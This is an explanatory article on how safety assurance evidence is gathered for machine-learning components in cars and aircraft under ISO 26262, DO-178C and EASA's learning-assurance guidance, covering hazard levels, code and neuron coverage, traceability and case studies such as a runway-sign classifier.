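# Assurance evidence for machine-learning components in cars and aircraft under ISO 26262, DO-178C and the EU AI Act

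## What a safety certifier asks for, and what a learned component is

Assurance evidence is any record, such as a test result, proof, review or service log, that a developer offers to support a claim that a system is acceptably safe. Car and aircraft makers have gathered it for their software for decades, and their methods assume that people first write down what the software should do and then turn that description into code. Machine learning (ML) removes the second step, because engineers fit the software's rules to examples instead of writing them. An ML component, called an "ML constituent" in aviation documents, is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, and it includes the data processing around that model.

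Most arguments about machine-learning components in cars and aircraft refer to one of three texts. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, which the American standards association RTCA issued in December 2011. The EU AI Act, a European Union regulation of 2024, is the only one of the three that is law. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) point out in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that aviation's industry documents carry no legal force, though regulators often accept them as a means of showing compliance. An aircraft maker may propose another method, but then has to persuade the regulator that it is adequate.

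### From hazard to level of rigour

Safety analysis starts with the whole vehicle. Engineers list what it must do, work out how each function could fail, and judge what would happen to people if it failed. That judgement determines how much evidence the software behind the function needs.

Take a network that detects pedestrians in the images from a car's front camera and triggers the emergency brake. It can miss a person, and the car drives on. It can also report a person who is not there, and the car brakes hard in front of following traffic. Under ISO 26262 engineers pair each hazard with a driving situation and rate the pair on three scales:

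- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability);
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). A hazard below the scale is labeled QM, for quality management, and the maker's ordinary quality process is enough. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) reprints the full matrix, which is equivalent to adding the ratings. If no rating is zero, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

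A component inherits its ASIL from a hazard in a particular vehicle, so the same network can have different ASILs in different cars. An analyst might rate a failure to brake for a pedestrian on a city street S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. If between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers would avoid the collision themselves, controllability is C2, the three numbers add up to 9, and the hazard gets ASIL C. If the car has no driver, controllability is C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D.

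Becker and his co-authors, working for the US Department of Transportation, applied the method to a generic 40-foot city bus. For automatic emergency braking, they rated both loss of braking and excessive braking ASIL C. They rated a system that detects objects and only alerts the driver QM, presumably because a driver who gets no warning can still look and brake. These ratings do not apply directly to cars, because bus drivers are trained and so get a better controllability rating than the public would. Carmakers' own ratings would be better evidence, but Becker and his co-authors found that most makers keep them private for competitive and liability reasons.

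Aircraft engineers base the assurance level on the severity of a failure, and they attach a probability to each severity category. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out this scheme for large aeroplanes in the United States, as one acceptable way of complying with the FAA's regulation on aircraft systems. The table below lists the categories, the Design Assurance Level (DAL) that each implies for software, and the number of objectives a developer must meet at that level under DO-178C.

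| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
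| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E | none |

No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, either. The FAA treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement and says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is "extremely improbable", its term for the 10⁻⁹ row.

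*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reconstructs the origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure. It assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 conditions. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Production runs now reach the thousands and aircraft fly more, so the same calculation today would give a stricter number, but regulators have kept the old one.

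The system's design matters as well as its function. In an illustrative analysis of an aircraft that lands by camera, Durand and colleagues classify an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic but an undetected runway as only major (level C, with a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach). The milder rating applies to a design in which the network does not operate the controls and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output.

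### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Engineers can work towards a probability target for hardware by counting how often parts break. Software does not wear out. When it fails, the mistake was there from the start, and the same input in the same state will cause the same failure every time. Engineers call such failures systematic, as opposed to random hardware failures. Software has a failure rate only in the sense that the triggering input occurs every so often in use, and nobody knows how often before release. Developers also can't measure that rate by running the program and counting failures, at least for the top row of the table, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

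The FAA instead accepts what it calls development assurance. Exhaustive tests and direct inspection can characterise everything a simple system does. A complex system has too many states for that, so the developer follows a planned set of methods for catching mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, and applies them more strictly the worse a failure would be. Techniques for quantifying software reliability have only a marginal place in DO-178C. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) has software reliability models under "Alternative Methods", along with product service history, the aviation term for a record of past operation.

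Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, openly acknowledges a gap in this reasoning. The aircraft's target is a probability, while the software has a list of objectives about correctness, which is longer at level A than at level C. These requirements don't explain why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

His answer, which builds on earlier work by others, is to treat assurance as grounds for believing that the software may be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, which leaves:

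P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume imperfection, which sets the first factor to 1, and ask for enough random testing to show that the second is below about 10⁻³. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the first being small. On that assumption, level A software could achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if the development process left about a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous flaw. Rushby does not believe it does. From the record of incidents, he puts the failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He supposes that system-level testing, for which developers take no formal credit, accounts for a factor of 10⁻³, which leaves roughly 10⁻⁴ as the chance that a dangerous flaw survives the assurance process. The estimate is rough,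 because he derives the formula for single demands and then applies it to hourly rates, and he says himself that he is cutting corners. It also concerns DO-178B, the previous edition. It is still a good reason not to treat "level A" as a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

He also reports that essentially all known flight-software failures came from wrong requirements, and none from programming errors. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. Flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified. The need for correct requirements is a problem for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write "detect pedestrians" as a set of conditions on pixels.

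### Evidence about the work and evidence about the thing

Process evidence shows that people did the work properly, and product evidence shows that the resulting product behaves properly. For the pedestrian detector, a record that a second annotator checked every label is process evidence, and the share of pedestrians the finished network misses in a test is product evidence. Both regimes use both kinds. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition of ISO 26262, has some requirements with a technical focus and others meant to demonstrate the organisation's capability.

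A network trained on carefully annotated data can still fail to detect children, so process evidence alone is never enough to show that it is safe. Process evidence owes its good reputation largely to aviation, where the safety record is excellent, but Rushby doubts that DO-178B deserves all the credit. Investigators also study every accident and incident, aircraft designs change slowly, in generations 10 or 20 years apart, and the few companies that build the systems mostly have long experience and a settled safety culture. Meeting the same objectives does not give a team new to the business any of these advantages.

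### Who accepts the evidence

The FAA certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in Europe. Both approve a complete aircraft or engine rather than its software alone because, as Rushby explains, many dangerous situations come from unforeseen interactions between supposedly separate systems. In the United States, engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of the detailed checking. Critics see a conflict of interest, while defenders reply that these engineers know the system better than any outsider could.

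The European Union and the United States differ more in how they regulate cars. A manufacturer in the European Union needs approval from a national type-approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, before it can sell a new model, and approval from one member state holds in all of them. No American authority approves new models in advance. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can then test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. In the United States, nobody outside the company may well read the evidence for a pedestrian detector until a crash is investigated.

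The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems either to assess conformity themselves or to use a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state), depending on the kind of system. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their existing authorities, because the Act applies to them through their own sector's legislation.

### How a pedestrian detector comes about

To develop the detector, a team first records street scenes with the camera it plans to use, and annotators draw a box around every pedestrian. The team then splits the images into training, validation and test sets. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate quality or certification team hold the test set and that developers never see it, so that the test score reflects how well the detector performs on new images.

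The network turns pixel values into boxes, each with a confidence score, through a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. It multiplies by numbers called weights, often millions of them, which are close to arbitrary at the start of training. The training program runs the network on some images, measures how far its boxes are from the annotators' boxes, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers use the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. Someone also has to pick a threshold, the score above which the car treats a box as a person. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed pedestrians but makes the car brake for shadows more often.

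The team then freezes the weights and installs the network in the car, where it performs inference, computing an output from each new image. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) contrasts this with online learning, in which the weights keep changing in service, and excludes online learning from its certification proposal. Durand and colleagues also exclude it, arguing that a model that kept learning after release would be running unverified.

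A frozen network of this kind is deterministic, so its errors are systematic, like those of ordinary software. The same image produces the same mistake every time. But a moving camera almost never records the same image twice, so the mistakes look random to the driver. Reading the code is little help because what the network has learned is in the weights. The code itself is a short piece of arithmetic that runs in much the same way for every image, so structural coverage (how much of the code the tests have exercised) also reveals little.

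### Stated conditions and a stated argument

A miss rate is meaningful only if the operating conditions are stated. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a component is meant to work, such as weather, speed, road type or range of inputs. Durand and colleagues also want the expected proportion of each condition, because the overall miss rate depends on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night. If nine tenths of its encounters happen by day, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.3 per cent. If the same car is sold to people who have half their encounters at night, the rate rises to about 1 per cent.

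An assurance case, also often called a safety case, is a structured argument that links a top safety claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. Rushby argues that all certification implicitly relies on such an argument. The DO-178B committee presumably worked through the argument in its debates but published only the list of evidence to collect. That works well while new systems resemble the ones the committee had in mind, but the developer of a pedestrian detector has to write the argument out. The smallest useful version has four nodes.

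| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the car does not expose pedestrians to unreasonable risk through missed detections. |
| Argument | The measured miss rate is low enough for this hazard, and it will hold on the road because the test images represent the ODD. |
| Product evidence | Miss rates on the test set, broken down by light, weather and distance. |
| Process evidence | Records of how the team collected, labelled and split the images, and of who had access to the test set. |

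The claim depends mostly on the inference expressed by the word "because". If the team took its pictures mainly on dry afternoons, the overall miss rate could be accurate for those pictures and the claim could still be false. A reviewer would have to check the collection records to find out.

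## Traceability and code coverage, and where a neural network breaks them

Developers of conventional avionics software support their safety claim with a chain of documents that runs from the aircraft's requirements down to the executable code. Traceability means that the links in this chain are recorded in both directions, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the reason for it. A trained neural network breaks this chain about halfway down.

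### The chain under DO-178C

The example below uses software that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a holding position, the line where it must stop until the controller clears it onto the runway. The requirements are invented, but the steps are those of DO-178C.

1. Systems engineers write a system requirement: the aircraft shall warn the crew when it nears a holding position. A separate safety assessment sets the software's level.
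2. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement about inputs and outputs: the software shall set the warning when the aircraft is moving and either the airport map or a sign detector reports a holding position.
3. They refine it into low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from without further information. One might state that "moving" means a ground speed above 2 knots.
4. A programmer writes the source code.
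5. A compiler translates it into executable object code, which the aircraft's computer runs.
6. Test engineers derive tests from the requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs, and run them on the object code.
7. Coverage analysis then checks the tests themselves. Engineers confirm that every requirement has tests and measure how much of the code those tests exercised.

Reviewers compare each level of requirements with the one above it. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, interprets the reviews of high-level requirements as showing that nothing was omitted and nothing extraneous was added. When developers have to add a requirement that doesn't follow from a higher one, they must report this "derived requirement" to the safety assessors. The report matters because DO-178C itself deals only with correctness, as Holloway and Graydon (2018) found in *Explicate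 ’78* when they reconstructed the standard's unstated argument for the FAA. Correct software is safe only if the requirements already contain everything needed for safety.

The higher the level, the more objectives need independence, meaning that the person who checks an item is not its author.

| Level | Objectives that need independence | Structural coverage | Main additions to the level below |
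|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 71 | MC/DC | MC/DC; checks on object code that does not trace to source code |
| B | 18 of 69 | Decision | Decision coverage; verifiability; compatibility with the target computer |
| C | 5 of 62 | Statement | Low-level requirements; source code; coding and design standards; statement coverage |
| D | 2 of 26 | None | |

Published counts of the independent objectives vary. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5, three more at every level than the lower counts. The lower counts fit better with Holloway and Graydon, who name 13 verification objectives that need independence at level B. Five quality-assurance objectives bring that to 18. The higher counts probably include the three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which are the same at every level.

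EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* says that applicants who use DO-178C should satisfy all the objectives for their software's level, so a developer can't simply leave out the ones that don't suit a neural network. Rushby points out that arguing for an alternative method is hard because DO-178C doesn't explain why its own methods meet the objectives.

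The developer chooses the order of work. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, describes a level A project run in short iterative cycles. He reports full compliance and 76 per cent less effort per requirement than in a comparable project that followed the traditional sequence. The evidence comes from only two projects at one company, but it suggests that training and retraining a network is not in itself the obstacle.

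### Three grades of coverage

The code for the holding-position warning needs only one decision, with three conditions:

```
warn = false;
if (moving && (on_map || sign_seen))
    warn = true;
```

Statement coverage means that every statement runs at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision also comes out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough to reach all three.

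| Test | moving | on_map | sign_seen | Required warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Test 1 alone executes every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage. MC/DC requires all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `moving`, tests 1 and 3 only in `on_map`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `sign_seen`. The outcome changes within each pair.

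Suppose the programmer typed `!sign_seen` ("no sign seen") by mistake. Tests 1 and 2 still pass, so a team that stopped at decision coverage could miss the error. Test 3 fails because the warning comes on with no holding position nearby, and test 4 fails because the warning stays off at a sign.

A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, but modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can usually be achieved with n + 1 tests. Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that MC/DC was a compromise. The committee behind DO-178B wanted level A logic fully explored but considered exhaustive truth tables impractical, so it adopted an approach that came from hardware testing and had been tried on three aircraft programmes. For the two weaker criteria, decision coverage and statement coverage, Holloway found hardly any justification beyond the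 committee's view that they were sufficient.

He also insists that structural coverage analysis is not a form of testing. Engineers write their tests from the requirements and then look at what code the tests left unexecuted. For example, a developer might forget to remove a line that silences the warning whenever a maintenance flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no requirement-based test sets it, and the line never runs during testing. An engineer who sees the gap in coverage has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Coverage analysis can therefore uncover functions nobody asked for that requirement-based testing would tend to miss.

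### The same chain in a car

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers a similar sequence for car software, from requirements through architecture, units and integration to tests. It has tables of methods, with a strength of recommendation for each ASIL, instead of a list of objectives that grows with the level. Developers choose a suitable combination of methods, preferring the more strongly recommended ones, and justify their choice. In the table below, "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

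| Coverage measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage of units | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage of units | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC of units | + | + | + | ++ |
| Function coverage at integration | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Call coverage at integration | + | + | ++ | ++ |

Branch coverage is close to DO-178C's decision coverage. The two integration measures are coarser. One is the share of functions that ran at least once, and the other is the share of function calls that did. ISO 26262 highly recommends requirement-based tests and static code analysis at every ASIL. It recommends formal verification only at ASIL C and D, with the weaker "+" rating.

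Part 8 of ISO 26262 adds a check on tools. Engineers judge whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the software or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. These judgments determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. At levels 2 and 3, engineers must qualify the tool, for instance by validating it. The check matters more for a neural network than for ordinary code because the training framework writes the weights, and an engineer can't spot a wrong weight by reading it.

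ISO 26262 also addresses malfunctions, so if a pedestrian detector runs as designed but misses someone, the missed detection is largely outside the standard's concept of a fault.

### A network that one test covers completely

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the simplest common type of artificial neuron. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to measure the contrast between neighbouring pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, a first step towards finding the edge of a sign:

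h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

A programmer would write the hidden layer as a loop that computes each neuron's sum and uses an `if` to replace negative sums with zero. For pixels 3 and 1, the first sum is 2 and stays as it is. The second is −2 and becomes zero, so y is 2, which is correct. This one test executes every statement and evaluates the `if` as both true and false. Since the `if` contains only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC.

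Now suppose training had got one weight wrong, so that y = h₁ − h₂. The test still passes, again with full coverage, but pixels 1 and 3 give −2 instead of 2. A coverage tool misses the error because it counts lines and branches, and the error is in the value of a weight.

The same is true of large networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) in which a single randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, makes the same observation.

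The loss is greatest for unintended functions. If a sign detector has learned to rely on the mown grass around signs, no unexecuted line of code will reveal this to an engineer. Code coverage doesn't reveal missing requirements either. If nobody thought to require detection of snow-covered signs, the same code still processes them as all other signs, and the first test has already executed it.

### Neuron coverage

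Pei and his co-authors proposed measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. With a threshold of zero, a test with pixel values 3 and 1 activates only the first of the contrast network's two neurons, so coverage is 50 per cent. Adding a test with pixel values 1 and 3 raises coverage to 100 per cent and exposes the wrong sign in the output.

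But the measure is easy to satisfy. Suppose training had instead produced h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 4x₂). Both tests would pass and both neurons would fire, yet pixels 5 and 1 would give a contrast of 6 instead of 4.

Researchers soon proposed stricter versions. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into intervals and count how many the tests reach. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts MC/DC by treating the neurons of one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Between the two tests in each pair, one condition neuron switches on or off, the others in its layer keep their state, and the decision neuron also switches.

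Studies of whether coverage criteria for neural networks help to find faults have mostly had discouraging results. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the early successes came from the test generators' search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They argued that the search would have found faults whether or not coverage rose, because such examples occur almost everywhere in the space that the criteria divide up.

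In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage by giving existing adversarial attacks an extra term that rewards activating more neurons. The test suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, their images were less natural, and the network's predictions were spread less evenly across classes.

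A network may fail on an altered image that a camera would never produce. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) therefore used natural inputs and grouped the misclassified ones to estimate how many distinct faults a test set reveals. The diversity of a test set's images was a much better guide to that number than the coverage criteria. These studies used public image classifiers, not avionics, but they are reason enough not to accept a neuron coverage figure in place of MC/DC.

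Even if a criterion did track faults, an engineer could not tell from an inactive neuron which requirement or test is missing. When a line of code goes unexecuted, the engineer can read it and look for its requirement.

### What developers can still trace

Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, because each weight takes part in many outputs and no requirement determined its value. Developers can trace how the weight came about. Durand and colleagues list what they should record for each training run:

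- the data and labels, including the split into training and validation sets;
- the architecture, the settings and the final weights;
- the hardware and the exact versions of all software;
- the initial weights and the seeds of the random number generators;
- the training logs.

They recommend treating changes to the data like engineering changes to a part, and storing images and labels under hashes (short codes computed from the content), which reveal any later alteration. With these records, a team can rebuild an earlier model, and an auditor can check that no image from the certification test set was used in training.

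Durand and colleagues consider much of this optional for certification itself. They would require only the certification data and whatever is needed to run the model, meaning its architecture, settings and weights. They reason that many different models could come from the same data, so the finished model has to be shown to work in tests anyway. This is consistent with their black-box approach, but if the detector fails in service, an investigator may lack the training records needed to look for a cause such as a batch of wrong labels.

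Even complete records of a model's origin can show, for example, that it was trained on version 12 of the data set and met its target on the test set, but not which images caused it to respond to grass.

### Level D and level C

SAE International and the European body EUROCAE set out these problems as early as 2021 in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a statement of concerns issued jointly as AIR6988 and ER-022. The statement compares the existing aerospace standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers build ML components, and outlines what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its concerns include requirements that exist only as data, gaps in training data, unintended behaviour, and uncertain outputs feeding into conventional systems. It also concludes that existing assurance methods are not enough on their own.

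Dmitriev and colleagues expected a new standard to take years and asked how far a neural network could meet the existing ones. In their workflow, engineers write the high-level requirements as ordinary text. They train and freeze the network during system development, before the software process starts. The trained network replaces the low-level requirements, and programmers implement its arithmetic in source code. The idea comes from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, under which engineers write code from an executable model.

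At level D the workflow meets every applicable objective. The objectives that a network can't meet, on tracing low-level requirements and on structural coverage, don't apply at this level. The developers still have to trace high-level requirements to system requirements, test the object code against the high-level requirements with normal and abnormal inputs, and show that every high-level requirement has tests. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance work as they do for other software.

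The paper also considers treating the weights as "parameter data", DO-178C's category for configuration tables and databases. It rejects this because a developer must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which it considers impossible for a large network. Calling the weights requirements avoids that duty at level D, but if the network has learned something wrong, the mistake is then in the requirements, and the code can implement it perfectly.

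Level C has no such exemption. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) attempted level C with a system that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The system can trigger a cockpit alert or automatic braking, for example if the aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance, so they assigned it level C. A version that only informs the pilots would be level D. They left fully autonomous taxiing, which would need level A or B, for later work.

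The solution was to build two different networks and a monitor that compares their outputs. One network is YOLOv2, a fast detector with a 19-layer core, implemented in MATLAB. The other is Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector with a 50-layer core, implemented in Python. Different people developed the two networks and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes overlap too little. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.32.

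The team examined 23 objectives that come in at level C and that ML affects. By their count they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the network instead of the final object code, and justified 5 by the two-network architecture. Their itemised list shows only four in the last group:

- identifying derived low-level requirements;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones;
- test coverage of low-level requirements;
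- statement coverage.

A neural network breaks these links, and the architecture does not repair them. Confidence rests instead on the expectation that two dissimilar networks will seldom make the same mistake, but the study gives no figure for how often they do. The threshold of 0.32 was chosen to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, and that does not show how many shared errors get through. For conventional programs, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on simulated pictures of similar airports could well make the same mistakes too.

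The classifier's traceability for data is more convincing. The requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. Tags link each image to the requirements it fulfils, and the DataTrace tool turns the tags into a matrix that reviewers can check for gaps. In the published matrix of 552 images, 228 show fair weather and only 48 show snow. The four weather tags add up to 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag. A reviewer can find such omissions in minutes, and a test score would not reveal them.

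### What has followed

The first agreement with a regulator that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe was limited to level D. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to replace a computationally heavy algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, its training data and process, and its test results, and they agreed on a method of compliance for this application. The FAA gave Collins no relief for the network being only one part of a larger system.

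EASA takes the same position, which could be a problem for the runway-sign design. Dmitriev and colleagues assigned each of their networks only level D, arguing that two dissimilar networks and a monitor together achieve level C. Aviation engineers have long used such reductions for conventional redundant systems, but a regulator would have to accept that the two networks are independent.

EASA has also said it will at first accept ML components only below levels A and B. The joint SAE and EUROCAE group that wrote the statement of concerns has been drafting a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, around a W-shaped process that adds a cycle for data and training to the usual one. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that its first release, then planned for mid-2026, would cover only levels C and D because the group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen,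 Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have shown selected applications to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, but that the standard verification methods do not suffice above that level.

Christensen and colleagues studied an unusual case in which developers can restore the missing link. In the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, the specification is a table that gives the right advisory for each combination of positions, speeds and other values. The table is too big for current avionics, so researchers train networks to reproduce it in less memory. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified open-source versions. They ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct answer in a lookup table wherever a network was wrong. In the best configurations, the networks got at least 97 per cent of entries right.

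Every output on the table's grid then traces to an entry in the specification, and the tests cover every grid point. The guarantee does not extend to values between grid points. The approach also requires a complete table, and no one can write one for the appearance of runway signs or pedestrians.

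## Learning assurance: how aviation replaces the missing links

Since a network's weights don't trace to requirements, European aviation regulators instead ask for learning assurance, which consists of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) defines it as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The ML component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise sufficiently and be robust. A network generalises if it performs about as well on new inputs as it did during development, and it is robust if it still works in bad conditions or with small disturbances to the input.

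The phrase about performance departs most from DO-178C. Conventional code either meets its requirement or contains an error, but a sign detector will miss some signs, so its requirement has to state how many misses are acceptable, and much of the evidence becomes statistical.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to code, and the right arm runs back up through the tests at each level. EASA's process for an ML component adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first V, developers work down from requirements to data and training, then up by verifying the trained model. In the second, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. The conventional parts of the system go through an ordinary V at the same time.

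| Stage | What the developer produces | EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A plan for learning assurance | DA-01 |
| Component requirements | Requirements, ODD, data quality requirements, preliminary architecture | DA-02 to DA-09 |
| Data management | Labelled and prepared data in three separate sets, with records of origin | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Model design and training | Model architecture, training settings and targets, generalisation bound, training records | LM-01 to LM-07 |
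| Model verification | Test results, stability and robustness analyses, description of the final model | LM-08 to LM-15 |
| Implementation | A version of the model for the aircraft's computer | LM-06 and the IMP series |
| Verification on the target hardware | Test results for that version, alone and within the system | IMP series |

EASA expects developers to repeat some of these stages many times. After a poor test result, they may have to go back to the training settings or even to the data.

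### Requirements and operating conditions

Objective DA-02 sets a minimum list of requirements for components such as the sign detector in the holding-position warning. Most of these requirements would suit any software, since they cover functions, safety, security and interfaces. The list also includes requirements to monitor whether the component is inside its ODD, to detect inputs unlike the data it learned from, and to record data in service. Developers therefore have to plan for evidence from operation before they collect any images.

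EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the ML component. Carmakers use "ODD" for the whole system, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, so the two industries can misunderstand each other. For the sign detector, the operational domain might cover airports, weather and taxiing speed. The ODD adds the camera's effects on the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the aircraft taxis in fog but the detector's ODD excludes fog, another part of the system has to cover that case. Occasionally a range is wider, because extra data from beyond the system's limit can improve the model near that limit.

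Under Objective DA-03, developers should trace each ODD parameter to the matching parameter of the operational domain, where one exists. Under DA-04, they should then define data quality requirements, which specify how accurate the labels must be, where the data may come from, and how completely the data must cover the ODD. These requirements come closest to replacing the missing low-level software requirements, though they describe what the examples should be like rather than what the code should do.

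Some data and training requirements will not follow from any higher-level requirement. DA-08 and DA-09 keep the DO-178C rule for these derived requirements, so developers must validate them and pass them to the safety assessors.

EASA sets objectives but, for many of them, only outlines how to meet them. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, found no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for defining an operational design domain (ODD), so they proposed a five-step procedure with standard tables. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier studies had for the same use. The procedure addresses seven objectives, and they say it is not enough for a complete assurance case.

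### Checking the data

Developers collect data that fit the ODD (DM-01), label them (DM-02), clean and transform them (DM-03 to DM-05), and divide them into training, validation and test sets (DM-06). They then verify the result (DM-07), including its completeness and representativeness. Completeness means that the data cover every part of the ODD, while representativeness means that conditions occur in the right proportions.

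One method EASA suggests for assessing completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. The runway-sign classifier described earlier had requirements for three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, which makes 48 boxes. The 552 images in its published matrix would average 11.5 per box. The requirements also gave ranges of distance, camera height and sideways offset. If a reviewer divides these into five, three and three bands, there are 2,160 boxes, and at least 1,608 of them must be empty. The same data set can look adequate or mostly empty depending on the bands chosen, so a claim of completeness means little unless it specifies the grid.

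Boxes also cover only the parameters somebody thought to list. EASA concedes that nobody can codify all possible image backgrounds. If the detector has learned to rely on the mown grass around signs, and grass is not an ODD parameter, the problem will stay hidden even when every box is full.

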